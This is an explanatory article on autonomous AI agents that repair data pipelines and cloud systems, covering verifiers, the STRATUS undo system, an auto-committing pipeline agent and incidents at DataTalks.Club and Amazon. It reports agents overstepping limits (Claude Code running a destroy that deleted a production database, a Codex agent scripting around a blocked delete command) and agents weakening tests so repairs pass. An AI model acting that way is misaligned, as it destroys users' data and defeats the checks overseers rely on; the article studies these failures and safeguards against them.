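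Checking the repair would then depend entirely on the verifier. Tagliabue and Greco took the idea from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program comes with evidence that it meets safety conditions set by its recipient, who therefore doesn't have to trust its author. A data verifier is less formal. It reads a branch and returns yes or no, based on whatever business conditions the verifier's author wrote down.

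Suppose the shop's ordering system used to subtract each refund from the original order. From Tuesday, it leaves the order unchanged and adds a separate row for the refund, with a positive amount and the word "refund" in a new column, `kind`. The revenue job accepts only the columns it knows, so it stops. The agent tells the job to ignore `kind` and reruns it on a branch. Sales were €10,000 and refunds €600, so revenue should be €9,400, but the repaired job adds the refunds and reports €10,600. An engineer might well have written this verifier:

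| Condition | Result of the wrong repair |
|---|---|
| The day has exactly one row | One row |
| Revenue is present and not negative | €10,600 |
| Revenue is within 30% of the average for that weekday | The average is €9,600, so anything from €6,720 to €12,480 passes |
| Revenue equals the sum of the cleaned orders | Both are €10,600, because both count refunds as sales |
| No earlier day has changed | No change |

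The repair passes, and revenue is almost 13% too high from then on. The fourth condition adds little, although it looks the strictest, because it compares two tables that contain the same mistake. A comparison with the refunds in the shop's accounts would reveal the error, but an engineer who had thought of refunds would probably have mentioned them to the agent too. A reviewer reading the patch might ask what `kind` means even though nobody foresaw the question, but that can't happen once the last human step is removed.

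Tagliabue and Greco ask whether agents can push silent bugs into production and answer "no more than humans can". A person's patch with the same mistake would pass the same verifier. But the person might have known about the refunds, and an agent that makes fifty repairs a night has fifty chances to get one wrong. Tagliabue and Greco don't measure how agents and people compare.

A stricter verifier could also check the steps the agent took. *Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of verifiers to test the written instructions that Bauplan gives to agents. A language model wrote the verifiers, and experts checked a sample. The verifiers test whether the agent avoided forbidden commands and whether each commit changed the lakehouse as intended. Such a verifier would catch an agent that deleted a colleague's table while fixing the revenue table. It would not catch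 the refunds unless the model that wrote it had interpreted `kind` correctly. The agent must also be unable to edit its verifier, or it could pass by weakening a condition.

### What a branch cannot undo

Suppose the wrong revenue figure stays in production from seven until noon, when an engineer restores the old table. Restoring the table does not cancel the restocking order that another program emailed to a supplier at eight, or reverse a payment that it requested from a bank. Bauplan's commits record tables, so an engineer cannot use them to bring back a server that an agent deleted, or to remove one that it created and the shop is still paying for. A manager who cut prices at nine because of the figure can raise them again, but the shop has already sold goods at the lower prices that morning.

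Bauplan's isolation prevents most such effects while a repair is still on its branch. They begin after the merge, when other programs and people start using the new figures. A wrong repair is therefore easy to discard before the merge but may be impossible to reverse fully afterwards.

Engineers can offset some effects that they cannot erase. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions compensatable and gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The shop could similarly cancel its restocking order. But compensation can fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and the cancellation would fail if the supplier had already shipped the goods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, describes rollback as the rarest capability in such systems, especially for outside effects such as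 payments and deletions.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that teams sort actions by whether anyone can compensate for them afterwards, and require explicit permission before an agent takes one that nobody can compensate for. Other designs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* hold outgoing messages in an outbox until a check has passed. The shop could hold the restocking email in an outbox until an engineer has approved the revenue table. This delays the order, and it helps only if the engineer notices the error.

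### STRATUS: undoing repairs on a live system

A running website, with its servers and customers, is harder to branch than a table, so an agent that repairs a website usually has to change the live system and reverse the change if it goes wrong. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM designed a system of several agents that does this without human involvement.

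One agent detects failures, a second diagnoses them, a third carries out repairs and a fourth undoes them. Before each repair, STRATUS saves the state of the system and calculates its severity:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of violated service agreements (such as a promised response time), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts, and a complete crash has infinite severity. The repair agent may run up to 20 commands before STRATUS calculates the severity again. If the severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

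Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression. They prove that after any number of completed attempts, severity is no higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. This holds because STRATUS keeps a change only if it has not raised the severity, and otherwise undoes it, which returns severity to its previous level. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that no attempt exceeds the command limit, and that undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly.

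To make that last assumption hold, STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that undoing may still fail for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

Even a perfect undo doesn't prevent harm during an attempt. In one STRATUS example, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent returns it to 15, and customers may see errors in the meantime. The severity formula also measures only failures that raise alarms. If an agent got the shop's revenue job running again but counted refunds as sales, the alert would clear, severity would fall and STRATUS would keep the repair.

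Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of problems in which a program breaks a small cloud application and checks whether the agent restores it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69%), where the best competing agent solved 46%, and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50%), where the best competing agent solved 9%. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved only two problems when allowed one attempt at each, and three when it could retry but not undo its failed repairs. This suggests that failed repairs left the applications harder to fix, though the test had only 13 problems.

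The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting the failing parts one after another. This worked because a restart cleared the artificial faults, but it wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

Much of the same team later built *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of 90 problems. The agents also face disk errors, several failures at once and "noise", meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the main fault. The table compares how often STRATUS and Claude Code fixed the failure when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than GPT-4o but no longer Anthropic's latest model.

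| Problems | STRATUS, no noise | STRATUS, noise | Claude Code, no noise | Claude Code, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| 13 new kinds of failure | 59.0% | 30.8% | 74.4% | 76.9% |

Without noise, STRATUS had the highest repair rate of all the agents, which Clark and colleagues credit to its ability to undo and retry. It fell well behind Claude Code when there was noise. This may be because an unrelated disturbance during a good repair raises the severity and causes STRATUS to undo the repair, but they did not test this.

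A successful repair also did not show that the agent had understood the failure. Without noise, STRATUS fixed 62% of the failures it had first misdiagnosed, compared with 89% of those it had diagnosed correctly. It sometimes corrected itself after further attempts, but at other times it applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. For these repairs, an audit record that stored only the first diagnosis and the final success would give the wrong cause.

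STRATUS also gives a reviewer little to examine in advance. *POLAR* (2026) criticises it because people can audit the undo steps only after the agent has acted. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a system that limits a repair agent to seven types of action and checks its complete plan before running any of it. If the plan breaks a rule, the system reports which one, and the agent has up to three attempts to produce an acceptable plan.

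## An agent that commits its own repairs: the dltHub and Snowflake case

Bauplan keeps an agent's repair on a branch until somebody merges it. Martin Seifert, the data lead at the Swiss NGO Pro Juventute, instead built an agent that works directly on the main version. When a job fails at night, the agent can edit the code, deploy it and rerun the job before anyone sees the change. *My pipeline inspector got hands* (Seifert, November 2026) describes the agent's tools and limits in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

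The agent connects two products. dlt is an open-source Python library for loading data, and the company dltHub sells a platform that schedules and runs pipelines written with it. Snowflake's Cortex agents are language-model agents that run on Snowflake's platform and act through tools the customer can define. Seifert's setup is large for one person. *dlt made agents good at building pipelines*, a post by dltHub's chief executive, Krzykowski, describes 25 pipelines that moved 155 million rows into Snowflake in a week, with one engineer in charge. It also quotes Seifert as having roughly 70 jobs.

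### From reading logs to editing code

The first version of the inspector agent could only diagnose. When a job failed, dltHub started a second job, which asked the Cortex agent what had gone wrong and posted the answer in Microsoft Teams. Seifert knew in the morning where to look but still had to make the repair. He also used a separate coding agent that wrote repairs, but he told dltHub that it "presents the fix to me before deploying anything". Seifert writes that he took time to check the inspector's diagnoses and gained some confidence in repairs written by agents. He then let the inspector apply repairs itself.

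dltHub's own product stops earlier. In an example from Krzykowski, an alert arrives at 03:12 because a new column has broken a table of support tickets. The agent finds the cause, tests a repair on a copy of the system and opens a pull request, which waits for a person. Paradime, another vendor, likewise has its agent put each repair on a new branch and open one pull request per failed run.

Three days before Seifert's post appeared, Snowflake's head of product, Christian Kleinerman, also said that agents should not change anything as important as a data pipeline unless a person reviews and approves the change, as 최 (2026) reported in *"업무 맥락 이해하는 AI 에이전트"⋯스노우플레이크, 기업용 에이전트 기능 고도화*. Snowflake's customers can evidently still build agents that make such changes without approval.

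Tsuji, chief technology officer of the clothing-rental company airCloset, has also removed the human reviewer. Tsuji's *Fixed Before Anyone Notices, Stronger After Every Fix* describes the company's system, in which an AI investigates each alert and opens a pull request, a second automated process reviews it, and the system merges it.

### What happens after a job fails

Suppose the online shop uses Seifert's agent. At 2 a.m. on Monday, the job that copies the previous day's orders fails. The job requests up to 1,000 orders at a time, but the company that runs the ordering system now rejects requests for more than 300.

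dltHub gives the agent the failed run's identifier. The agent then fetches the record of that run, the end of its log, the runs before and after it, and the job's source code. From these it assigns the failure to a class, which determines what it may do next. Seifert names four of the classes. The examples are from the shop.

| Class | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| `transient` | The network drops for a minute | Run the job once more |
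| `code` | The job cannot read a new date format | Edit the code, deploy it and re-run the job |
| `config` | A setting names a folder that has moved | Edit the setting, deploy it and re-run the job |
| `upstream_data` | The till sends orders without customer numbers | Report the diagnosis only |

The log shows a limit of 300, so the agent chooses the class `config` and calls a tool named `Apply_Fix`. It submits the run's identifier, the class, its confidence, one sentence of explanation and a list of edits. Each edit consists of a file's location, the exact text to replace and the new text. Here, the agent replaces `limit = 1000` with `limit = 300`.

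`Apply_Fix` is a stored procedure, a program kept in the Snowflake database. It checks the request, applies the edit to the main branch of the code (`master`), deploys the new version and restarts the job. If that run fails, the procedure rolls the repair back. The agent doesn't wait for the result, so the decision to roll back doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the repair.

The old text must occur exactly once in the file. If a colleague has changed the line since the agent read it, the procedure finds no match and makes no edit. If the same text occurs twice, the procedure cannot determine which occurrence the agent meant to change. The exact-match rule prevents edits in the wrong place, but it does not check whether 300 is the right number.

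### What the limits stop

Before changing anything, `Apply_Fix` checks the history of runs and repairs. It rejects the request if the run didn't fail, if the agent has already tried to repair that run, if an earlier repair started the run, or if the job has had three attempts in the past 24 hours. These rules are much stronger than the same rules written into the agent's instructions, because the procedure applies them regardless of the model's output.

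The ban on repairing a run that a repair started prevents the most obvious loop, in which an agent edits the code, causes a new error and edits the code again. An example in Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives a good reason to stop there. An agent mistakenly believed it had moved some files to a new directory because all its commands had apparently succeeded. Vanlightly doubts that anyone should let such an agent repair the damage, since it would start from the same false belief about the system.

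But the ban covers only the run that the repair started. The next night's scheduled run is new, so the agent may edit the same job again. If a wrong repair makes another job fail, that job still has all three attempts.

The limit of three attempts also applies to each job separately, so Seifert's 70 jobs could have 210 attempts in a day. At a company with 200 jobs, an agent under the same rule could make 600 changes a day, more than anyone could read. On most days only a few jobs fail, but one shared fault can stop all of them at once. Chen, Pham and McAlister, writing for the software company Elastic, describe a script that safely restarts one failed service. When a configuration error makes every service fail at once, the same script can set off a chain of restarts that takes down the whole platform. A team could add a limit across all jobs, such as ten edits a night, or pause repairs whenever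 many jobs fail within a few minutes.

The confidence requirement is weaker because the agent supplies the answer. The tool's description says that confidence "must be high", so a model that has settled on a repair can simply enter "high". The procedure can look up how many attempts a job has had, but it has no similar record to check the model's stated confidence against. The agent also supplies the class, so if it mistakes bad incoming data for a wrong setting, it gains permission to edit.

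Seifert also gave the agent a tool named `Second_Opinion`. The description of `Apply_Fix` doesn't list a second opinion as a required input, or the lack of one as a reason to reject a repair. A second opinion helps most when it draws on different evidence. Another model that reads the same log would probably agree that the limit should be 300. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI-Generated Data Pipelines* (Bergh, 2026) proposes the rule that an agent should never grade its own work, and recommends tests generated from the data itself. Bergh's company, DataKitchen, sells software for such tests.

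Bergh also describes a harmful retry in which a job loads 1,000 rows but reports an error, an agent runs it again, and the table ends up with 2,000 rows. Seifert's limit of one retry prevents five or ten duplicate loads, but a single duplicate is enough to double a day's recorded revenue, unless the job replaces the day's rows instead of adding to them.

A table records every retry and repair, with the failed run, the new run, the class, the stated confidence and a status. One of the twelve statuses marks a repair that the procedure rolled back, and another marks a failed rollback. No status marks a repair that ran successfully but later turned out to be wrong, so such a repair stays in the table as `succeeded` unless somebody corrects the entry. The agent also stores a link to the trace of its own work, so a reviewer can see what it read before deciding.

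Finally, Seifert built an off switch. A second table can hold a row for each action, and setting `enabled` to false in that row stops the action. If an action has no row, the agent may perform it. This is convenient when an engineer adds a new tool, but an engineer who misspells an action's name while trying to disable it at night may believe that repairs are off when they are still on. If a missing row meant "off", the same mistake would at worst leave a broken job waiting until morning.

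### A repair that runs can still be wrong

The shop's job runs again with the new setting and finishes without an error, so the procedure keeps the repair. But the shop had 400 orders on Sunday. The old request for 1,000 orders always returned the whole day's orders, so nobody had written code to ask for a second page of results. With the limit at 300, the job loads only the first 300 orders, and the dashboard shows revenue of €7,500 instead of €10,000.

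The correct repair was to keep requesting pages until none remained. The agent's repair removed the error message without meeting the need behind the request. Seifert's rollback cannot catch this mistake because it starts only when the re-run fails. dltHub likewise warns on its own blog that a "Success" code shows only that the pipeline ran.

Errors like this also happen without agents and can last. *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes a pipeline at the marketing company InMarket that ran for eleven days with no reported errors while its audience counts were 40% wrong. An advertising network had renamed a field, so records in two tables no longer matched. No alert fired, and the company found out only because a client's campaign was doing badly. If an agent's edit had caused the mismatch, a rollback like Seifert's would have left it in place for all eleven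 days.

A team can make the re-run harder to pass by adding checks on incoming data to the dlt pipeline. A failed check that stops the job also triggers the rollback. But all 300 orders would pass a check that every order has a customer number.

dbt Labs, which makes a widely used tool for SQL transformations, sets a higher standard in the documentation for its own debugging agent. Where practical, a test should fail before the repair and pass after it. In the shop, the test could compare the number of loaded orders with the total that the ordering system reports for the day. Before the repair, the table has 0 of 400 orders and the test fails. After the agent's edit, it has 300 of 400 and the test fails again, so the procedure would roll the edit back. Somebody would have to choose that test, and an agent that thought the problem was only the size of the request might not.

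### Fifty repairs with a 3% error rate

Even a low rate of silent errors adds up. As an illustration, assume that 3% of an agent's repairs run successfully but produce wrong data, and that each repair is right or wrong independently of the others. The 3% is an invented figure, and real rates vary with the agent and the fault. The chance that a given repair has no silent error is 0.97, so the chance that 50 repairs in a row have none is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 0.22. The chance of at least one silent error is therefore

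1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. After ten repairs the chance is 26%, it passes one half at the 23rd repair, and after 100 it reaches 95%. An agent that makes one repair a night gets to 50 in seven weeks. Cutting the error rate to 1% would still leave a chance of about 40% over the same 50 repairs.

The damage depends as much on how long the errors last. On average, the number of wrong repairs in force at any time is

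repairs per day × share that are wrong × days until someone finds the error

If an agent makes ten repairs a day, 3% of them are wrong, and each error goes unnoticed for eleven days, as InMarket's problem did, the pipeline will contain an average of about three undetected errors at any time (10 × 0.03 × 11). If people found each error after one day, the average would be 0.3. A team that cannot make its agent more accurate can still reduce the harm by finding errors sooner.

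### How one wrong repair leads to the next

The calculation treats the repairs as separate events, but jobs in a pipeline read one another's output. The shop's missing orders could lead to two more repairs within a week.

| Time | What fails | The agent's edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | The ordering system rejects a request for 1,000 orders | Request 300 orders | 300 of 400 orders load |
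| Monday, 02:20 | The revenue job requires at least 350 orders a day | Lower the minimum to 250 | The dashboard shows €7,500 |
| Sunday, 03:00 | The sales forecast expects 400 orders a day, a third more than the table shows | Train on the last seven days instead of the last year | The forecast falls to 300 orders a day |

At 02:20 a test catches the first error, and the agent weakens the test to get past it. The edit looks reasonable to an agent that examines only the revenue job, because the ingestion job has just succeeded, the code has no bug, and only a number in a settings file is blocking the revenue job. On Sunday, a week of consistent figures makes it look as if the shop now has 300 orders a day.

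None of Seifert's limits on repetition would stop this sequence, because the edits concern three jobs with one attempt each. The schedule started all the failed runs and every re-run finished, so the table of attempts lists three successes and nothing that connects them.

The agent could have stopped the sequence itself by classifying the second failure as `upstream_data`, which permits only a report. It would have needed to ask why the number of orders had dropped and check whether an agent had recently changed the job that supplies them. A fixed rule could enforce that check by using the lineage to block repairs to any job whose inputs come from another job that an agent edited in the past week. A person would then look at the 02:20 failure, but the rule would also delay some good repairs, particularly in a pipeline where one early job feeds everything else.

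The wrong forecast can even become accurate. If the shop buys enough stock for 300 orders a day while customers want 400, it will run out of popular goods and lose orders. Sales then fall towards the forecast, so the model appears to improve when the two are compared.

Suppose instead that an engineer finds and corrects the paging mistake after eight days, before the shelves are empty. All 400 orders load the next night. But another test, meant to catch duplicate orders, stops the revenue job whenever a day's count is more than 25% above the past week's average. That average is 300, so the correct count is 33% above it, and the agent receives an alert about good data. From the recent history, it could reasonably but wrongly conclude that 100 of the orders are duplicates.

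The engineer also has to find the other two edits, because correcting the first doesn't reverse them. Until someone restores the old minimum, the revenue job will accept any day with at least 250 orders, so the next loss of 100 orders will pass unnoticed.

An agent can carry a mistake forward in its memory as well as in the data, as when the shop's system stored a lucky restart as the cure for a failure. Holloran (2026), in *Flake or Failure?*, describes agents that watch the automatic tests of eight software projects. The agents had learned two false rules about harmless failures: that preview versions of a website always failed in a certain project, and that the password store caused a whole group of test failures. Holloran's remedy is to require the agent to read the log before it classifies any failure. Seifert's agent fetches the log each time, which helps, but it cannot tell from a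 log that an earlier repair distorted the data.

If a wrong repair makes later ones more likely to fail, the chance of at least one silent error is still 78%, because it depends only on what happens up to the first error. However, more errors will follow on average. If the tenth repair is the first wrong one and the error rate then rises from 3% to 20%, the remaining 40 repairs will contain an average of eight errors instead of 1.2.

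If the 50 repairs come in five batches of ten, each with a shared cause, and the agent makes the same edit throughout a batch, then all ten repairs are right or all ten are wrong. The chance of any silent error falls to 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, but an error then affects ten jobs at once. The average number of wrong repairs is 1.5 whether or not they are batched. A team with such batches could go months without a silent error and reasonably conclude that its agent was safe.

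### Why one engineer might still choose this

Seifert has good reasons to accept some of this risk. There is one engineer for about 70 jobs, so no colleague can review a repair at two in the morning. Without the agent, Seifert either leaves the job until morning or edits the code half asleep. A failed job can also hold up every job that depends on it, so a correct repair to one setting may save a whole night's work.

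The edits are short enough to inspect, and the code's history makes them easy to reverse. dlt also marks every row with the identifier of the load that wrote it. After a wrong repair, once the shop's engineer knows which runs used the wrong limit, they can find the affected rows and load those days again.

Seifert also gave the agent authority in stages. The read-only period let him compare its diagnoses with his own at little risk to production. This comparison is better evidence than a vendor's demonstration because the failures came from his own pipelines, but it tested diagnosis more directly than repair. An agent can correctly report that the ordering system rejects large requests and still choose the wrong fix. Seifert had also seen repairs from his other coding agent, but he had reviewed those before they reached production.

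A team could let the agent make repairs at night and review them the next morning. The table of attempts already lists the night's changes, and five one-line edits might take ten minutes to read. An engineer who sees the change from `limit = 1000` to `limit = 300` may well ask what happens to the 301st order. By then the dashboard will have shown one wrong figure, but the engineer can fix the error before the forecast trains on a week of missing orders.

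## DataTalks.Club: a clean-up that deleted the production database

On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Claude Code had far wider access than Seifert's agent, which can make only the changes that a fixed procedure allows. The community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, had only wanted to add a second website to his cloud infrastructure. That change went wrong, and during the attempts to repair it, Claude Code deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard scores.

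Most of what outsiders know comes from Grigorev himself, in his post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* and a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The post and the interview agree on the main events but differ on a few details. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1424*, is based on his post and one news report.

### One Terraform project for two websites

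Grigorev was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The course platform already ran there, and Terraform managed its database, servers and network. Claude advised him to create a separate Terraform project for the new site. Grigorev told it to use the existing one so both sites could share a private network and save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. From then on, a Terraform command meant for the new site could also change or delete the course platform. He could have seen the risk by asking what `terraform destroy` would delete if someone ran it in the shared project's folder.

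At about ten in the evening, Grigorev let Claude run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. Claude was already creating them while he took this in, because he had started it in a mode that skips permission prompts. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. Claude correctly answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. Grigorev had recently changed laptops and thought the state file, which holds that record, was in S3, AWS's online file storage. It was on the old laptop, so Terraform had begun to build a second copy of everything.

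Claude had been told to reuse the existing infrastructure, but it went ahead with a Terraform plan that would build it all again. Comparing the number of resources in the plan with the expected five or six would have exposed the problem before Terraform created anything. Running `terraform state list`, which prints the resources in the state file, would also have exposed it, because the list would have been empty.

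### Two sound repairs that clashed

Grigorev now had unwanted duplicates in his account and a Terraform folder without its proper state file, and he worked on both problems at once.

He asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, which acts on resources directly, without using Terraform's state file. In the interview, he recalls telling Claude to leave production alone and to show him a list first. In his earlier post, Claude reports that it has identified the duplicates and is deleting them, which suggests it didn't wait for him to approve a list. He believed Claude had picked the right resources, and neither account suggests that this step damaged production. Creation times would have been an easy way to check, since every duplicate was less than an hour old.

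Meanwhile, he packed the Terraform folder on his old laptop, including the state file, into an archive and copied it to his new laptop. The clean-up was still running, but he thought it had finished and pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the one from that evening. Grigorev didn't notice, though looking at the folder or running `terraform state list` again would have shown him the production database.

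Some of the duplicates would not delete cleanly. Claude said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, who believed the state file still listed only the duplicates. Claude's explanation relied on the same assumption, even though Claude had unpacked the archive.

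Claude's reason for using `terraform destroy` would have been sound with that evening's state file, because Terraform would have deleted only the duplicates. But the restored file also listed the course platform's resources. Terraform had created those too, so the same reason applied equally to them.

Restoring the old state file was also a good repair. If Claude had run `terraform plan` next, Terraform would have recognised the existing platform and proposed adding only the few resources the new site needed. Each repair would have worked alone, but restoring the state file changed what the destroy command would delete. Running `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists what a destroy would remove without removing it, would have shown this before the deletion.

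At about eleven, the command deleted the database, the private network, the servers, the load balancers that distribute visitors among them, and the machine that administrators log in through. Grigorev found the course site down and asked Claude where the database was, and Claude replied that it was gone.

### Why the backups disappeared as well

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a snapshot of the database at two every night. But when he looked for the snapshots, he found none. A log showed that AWS had made the latest one, but clicking on the entry opened nothing.

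Deleting a database in RDS, AWS's database service, also deletes these automated backups immediately by default, but not snapshots that a user took by hand, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Customers have been able to choose to keep the automated backups since 2018 (AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*). Terraform also deletes them by default, according to OpenFabr's *Resource*, a copy of the relevant documentation. Grigorev teaches Terraform but did not know about this default. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer who proposed changing the setting also called the default surprising.

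Grigorev had no support plan that covered technical problems, so around midnight he bought one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied within 40 minutes. It confirmed that the database and all its snapshots were gone, but then found a snapshot on AWS's side that he could not see. After a call and an internal escalation, AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev rebuilt the database from it and counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers.

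He gives no count from before the deletion, so it is unclear from the figure whether all the data came back, though most of it probably did. If AWS restored that day's 2 a.m. snapshot, anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would have been missing.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether such a recovery is possible. *DeleteDBInstance* describes the deleted backups as unrecoverable, but *Deleting a DB instance* advises customers to contact Support at once because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. In *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a former AWS employee wrote that Grigorev was extremely lucky and that the company could almost never recover data customers had deleted. The former employee suspected that Support had merely found a final snapshot,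 which RDS takes before a deletion unless the request says to skip it. Grigorev had not planned for any copy to survive, and he writes that the request told AWS to delete everything, which suggests there was no final snapshot.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

Grigorev began adding safeguards while he waited for AWS. The table shows what each safeguard would have changed that night if it had been the only one he had.

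| Safeguard | Duplicates at ten | Deletion at eleven | Course data |
|---|---|---|---|
| State file kept in S3 | Prevented | Probably prevented, with no duplicates to clean up | Safe |
| Deletion protection on the database | Not prevented | Database survives | Safe |
| Backups outside Terraform | Not prevented | Not prevented | Recoverable without AWS Support, but up to a day old |
| Daily restored copy | Not prevented | Not prevented | Recoverable from the copy, also up to a day old |
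| Manual review of every plan | Prevented if he read the list | Prevented if he read the list | Safe |

Keeping the state file in S3 removes the original cause, because every computer then uses the same record. It doesn't protect against a later `terraform destroy`, and if both websites share one state file, a destroy meant for either still deletes both. Grigorev has since given the new site its own Terraform project, as Claude had first advised. HashiCorp also recommends keeping old versions of the state file, which lets a team recover the file after a mistake but doesn't restore a deleted database.

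Deletion protection prevents a resource from being deleted until someone switches the protection off. Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting rejects any plan that would delete the database, so the whole command would have stopped before it removed anything. AWS's protection blocks any request to delete the database, whichever program sends it. With AWS's protection alone, Terraform might still have deleted the servers first, but Grigorev could have rebuilt those fairly quickly from his Terraform files.

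AWS turns on its deletion protection by default for databases that people create on its website. Terraform leaves that protection off by default, so a database that an agent creates with Terraform starts without it unless someone asks for it. Terraform's own setting for preventing deletion stops working if someone removes the database's entry from the text files, because Terraform reads the setting from there, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*.

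An agent can also turn off either protection if its credentials allow it. The error message in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* suggests disabling `prevent_destroy` or narrowing the command to other resources. That advice is useful to an engineer who knows why the protection is there, but an agent trying to finish a clean-up might simply follow it. Denying the agent permission to change AWS's setting would make that protection much harder to bypass.

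An independent backup survives the deletion of the original because no setting or command ties the two together. Grigorev now exports the database to S3 every night and keeps earlier versions of the files, so that someone who deletes one by mistake can get it back. However, the files are in the same AWS account as the database, so an agent with full access to that account could delete both. A commenter on Hacker News recommended Object Lock, an S3 feature that can stop even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date.

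The restore test runs at about three every morning. A program builds a copy of the database from the two o'clock backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then counts the rows in one table to check that the copy works. AWS stops the copy so that Grigorev pays only for storage, and the system deletes the previous day's copy. If production fails, he can start the latest copy and send visitors there.

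This is good practice, but the test would not have revealed the flaw in his old backups. It would have passed every night before 26 February, because the backups existed as long as the production database did. To find the flaw, he would have had to delete a trial database and then try to restore it. The copy would have saved his data, though, because the state file didn't list it and Terraform would not have deleted it.

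The row count is a weak check of the contents. It succeeds on an empty table unless the program compares the result with the previous day's count. It also wouldn't detect the error if an agent had given every student the wrong score. Because the system replaces the copy daily, an error that goes unnoticed for a week would also be in the copy, and Grigorev would need an older backup to undo it.

Manual review is the only one of these safeguards that could have exposed both the missing state file and the switched one. Under Grigorev's new rules, an agent may not run Terraform commands or write files. He generates a plan, reads it and runs the commands himself. He had noticed the hundred unexpected resources within moments, so he would probably have noticed his production database in a list of deletions. A single database replacement among forty routine edits would be easier to miss, which is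 a good reason to keep deletion protection on as well.

### Grigorev saw the command and let it run

Grigorev supervised the repairs at his computer. He questioned the agent, stopped it once and read its reason for using `terraform destroy` before the command deleted the production database. His supervision failed because he judged each repair by what he believed was in the folder, and the agent had changed the folder's contents.

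A permission prompt would have helped at ten, when Grigorev needed a few more seconds to react to the long plan. At eleven it would probably have made no difference, because he agreed with the command and recalls thinking, "Let's nuke it." To change his mind, a prompt would have had to show him which resources Terraform was about to delete.

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault because he delegated commands he should have checked, trusted backups he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* likewise attributes the loss to improper supervision. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Fortune published Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026). Some commenters on Hacker News argued that nobody should let a language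 model run Terraform at all. Another replied that no one checks an agent's every step as closely as their own work.

In the interview, Grigorev again declines to blame Claude, but he adds that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run `terraform destroy`. He knew what the file was but not where it had gone, whereas Claude had put it there. He accepts responsibility, but that doesn't mean the agent worked well. A careful engineer who had just replaced the state file would have listed its contents before running the command, especially after being told to leave production alone.

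He also doubts that blocking particular commands is enough. He mentions a Twitter post about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which was blocked from using the command for deleting files and wrote a Python script that deleted them anyway. For anything serious, he says, an agent should have no way to reach production. If each of his services had its own team, he would put development and production in separate AWS accounts.

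Grigorev works alone, however, and has kept everything in one account to avoid the extra work. He says he doesn't want to give up the time agents save him, and that he now has backups he trusts. He says he is probably still overconfident in his Terraform skills.

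## Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS: agents with more access than anyone intended

Alexey Grigorev knew that Claude Code could change his production systems. In two other cases, at Amazon in December 2025 and at the small software company PocketOS in April 2026, agents had access that nobody had meant to give them. The PocketOS agent used that access to delete a production database. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what happened in the Amazon case.

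### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself. On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage at AWS in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the system it was working on. A tool that customers use to track their AWS spending then stopped working for 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said the engineers "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention".

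Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls".

| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A cost-tracking service in parts of mainland China | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| For how long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated an environment | No description |
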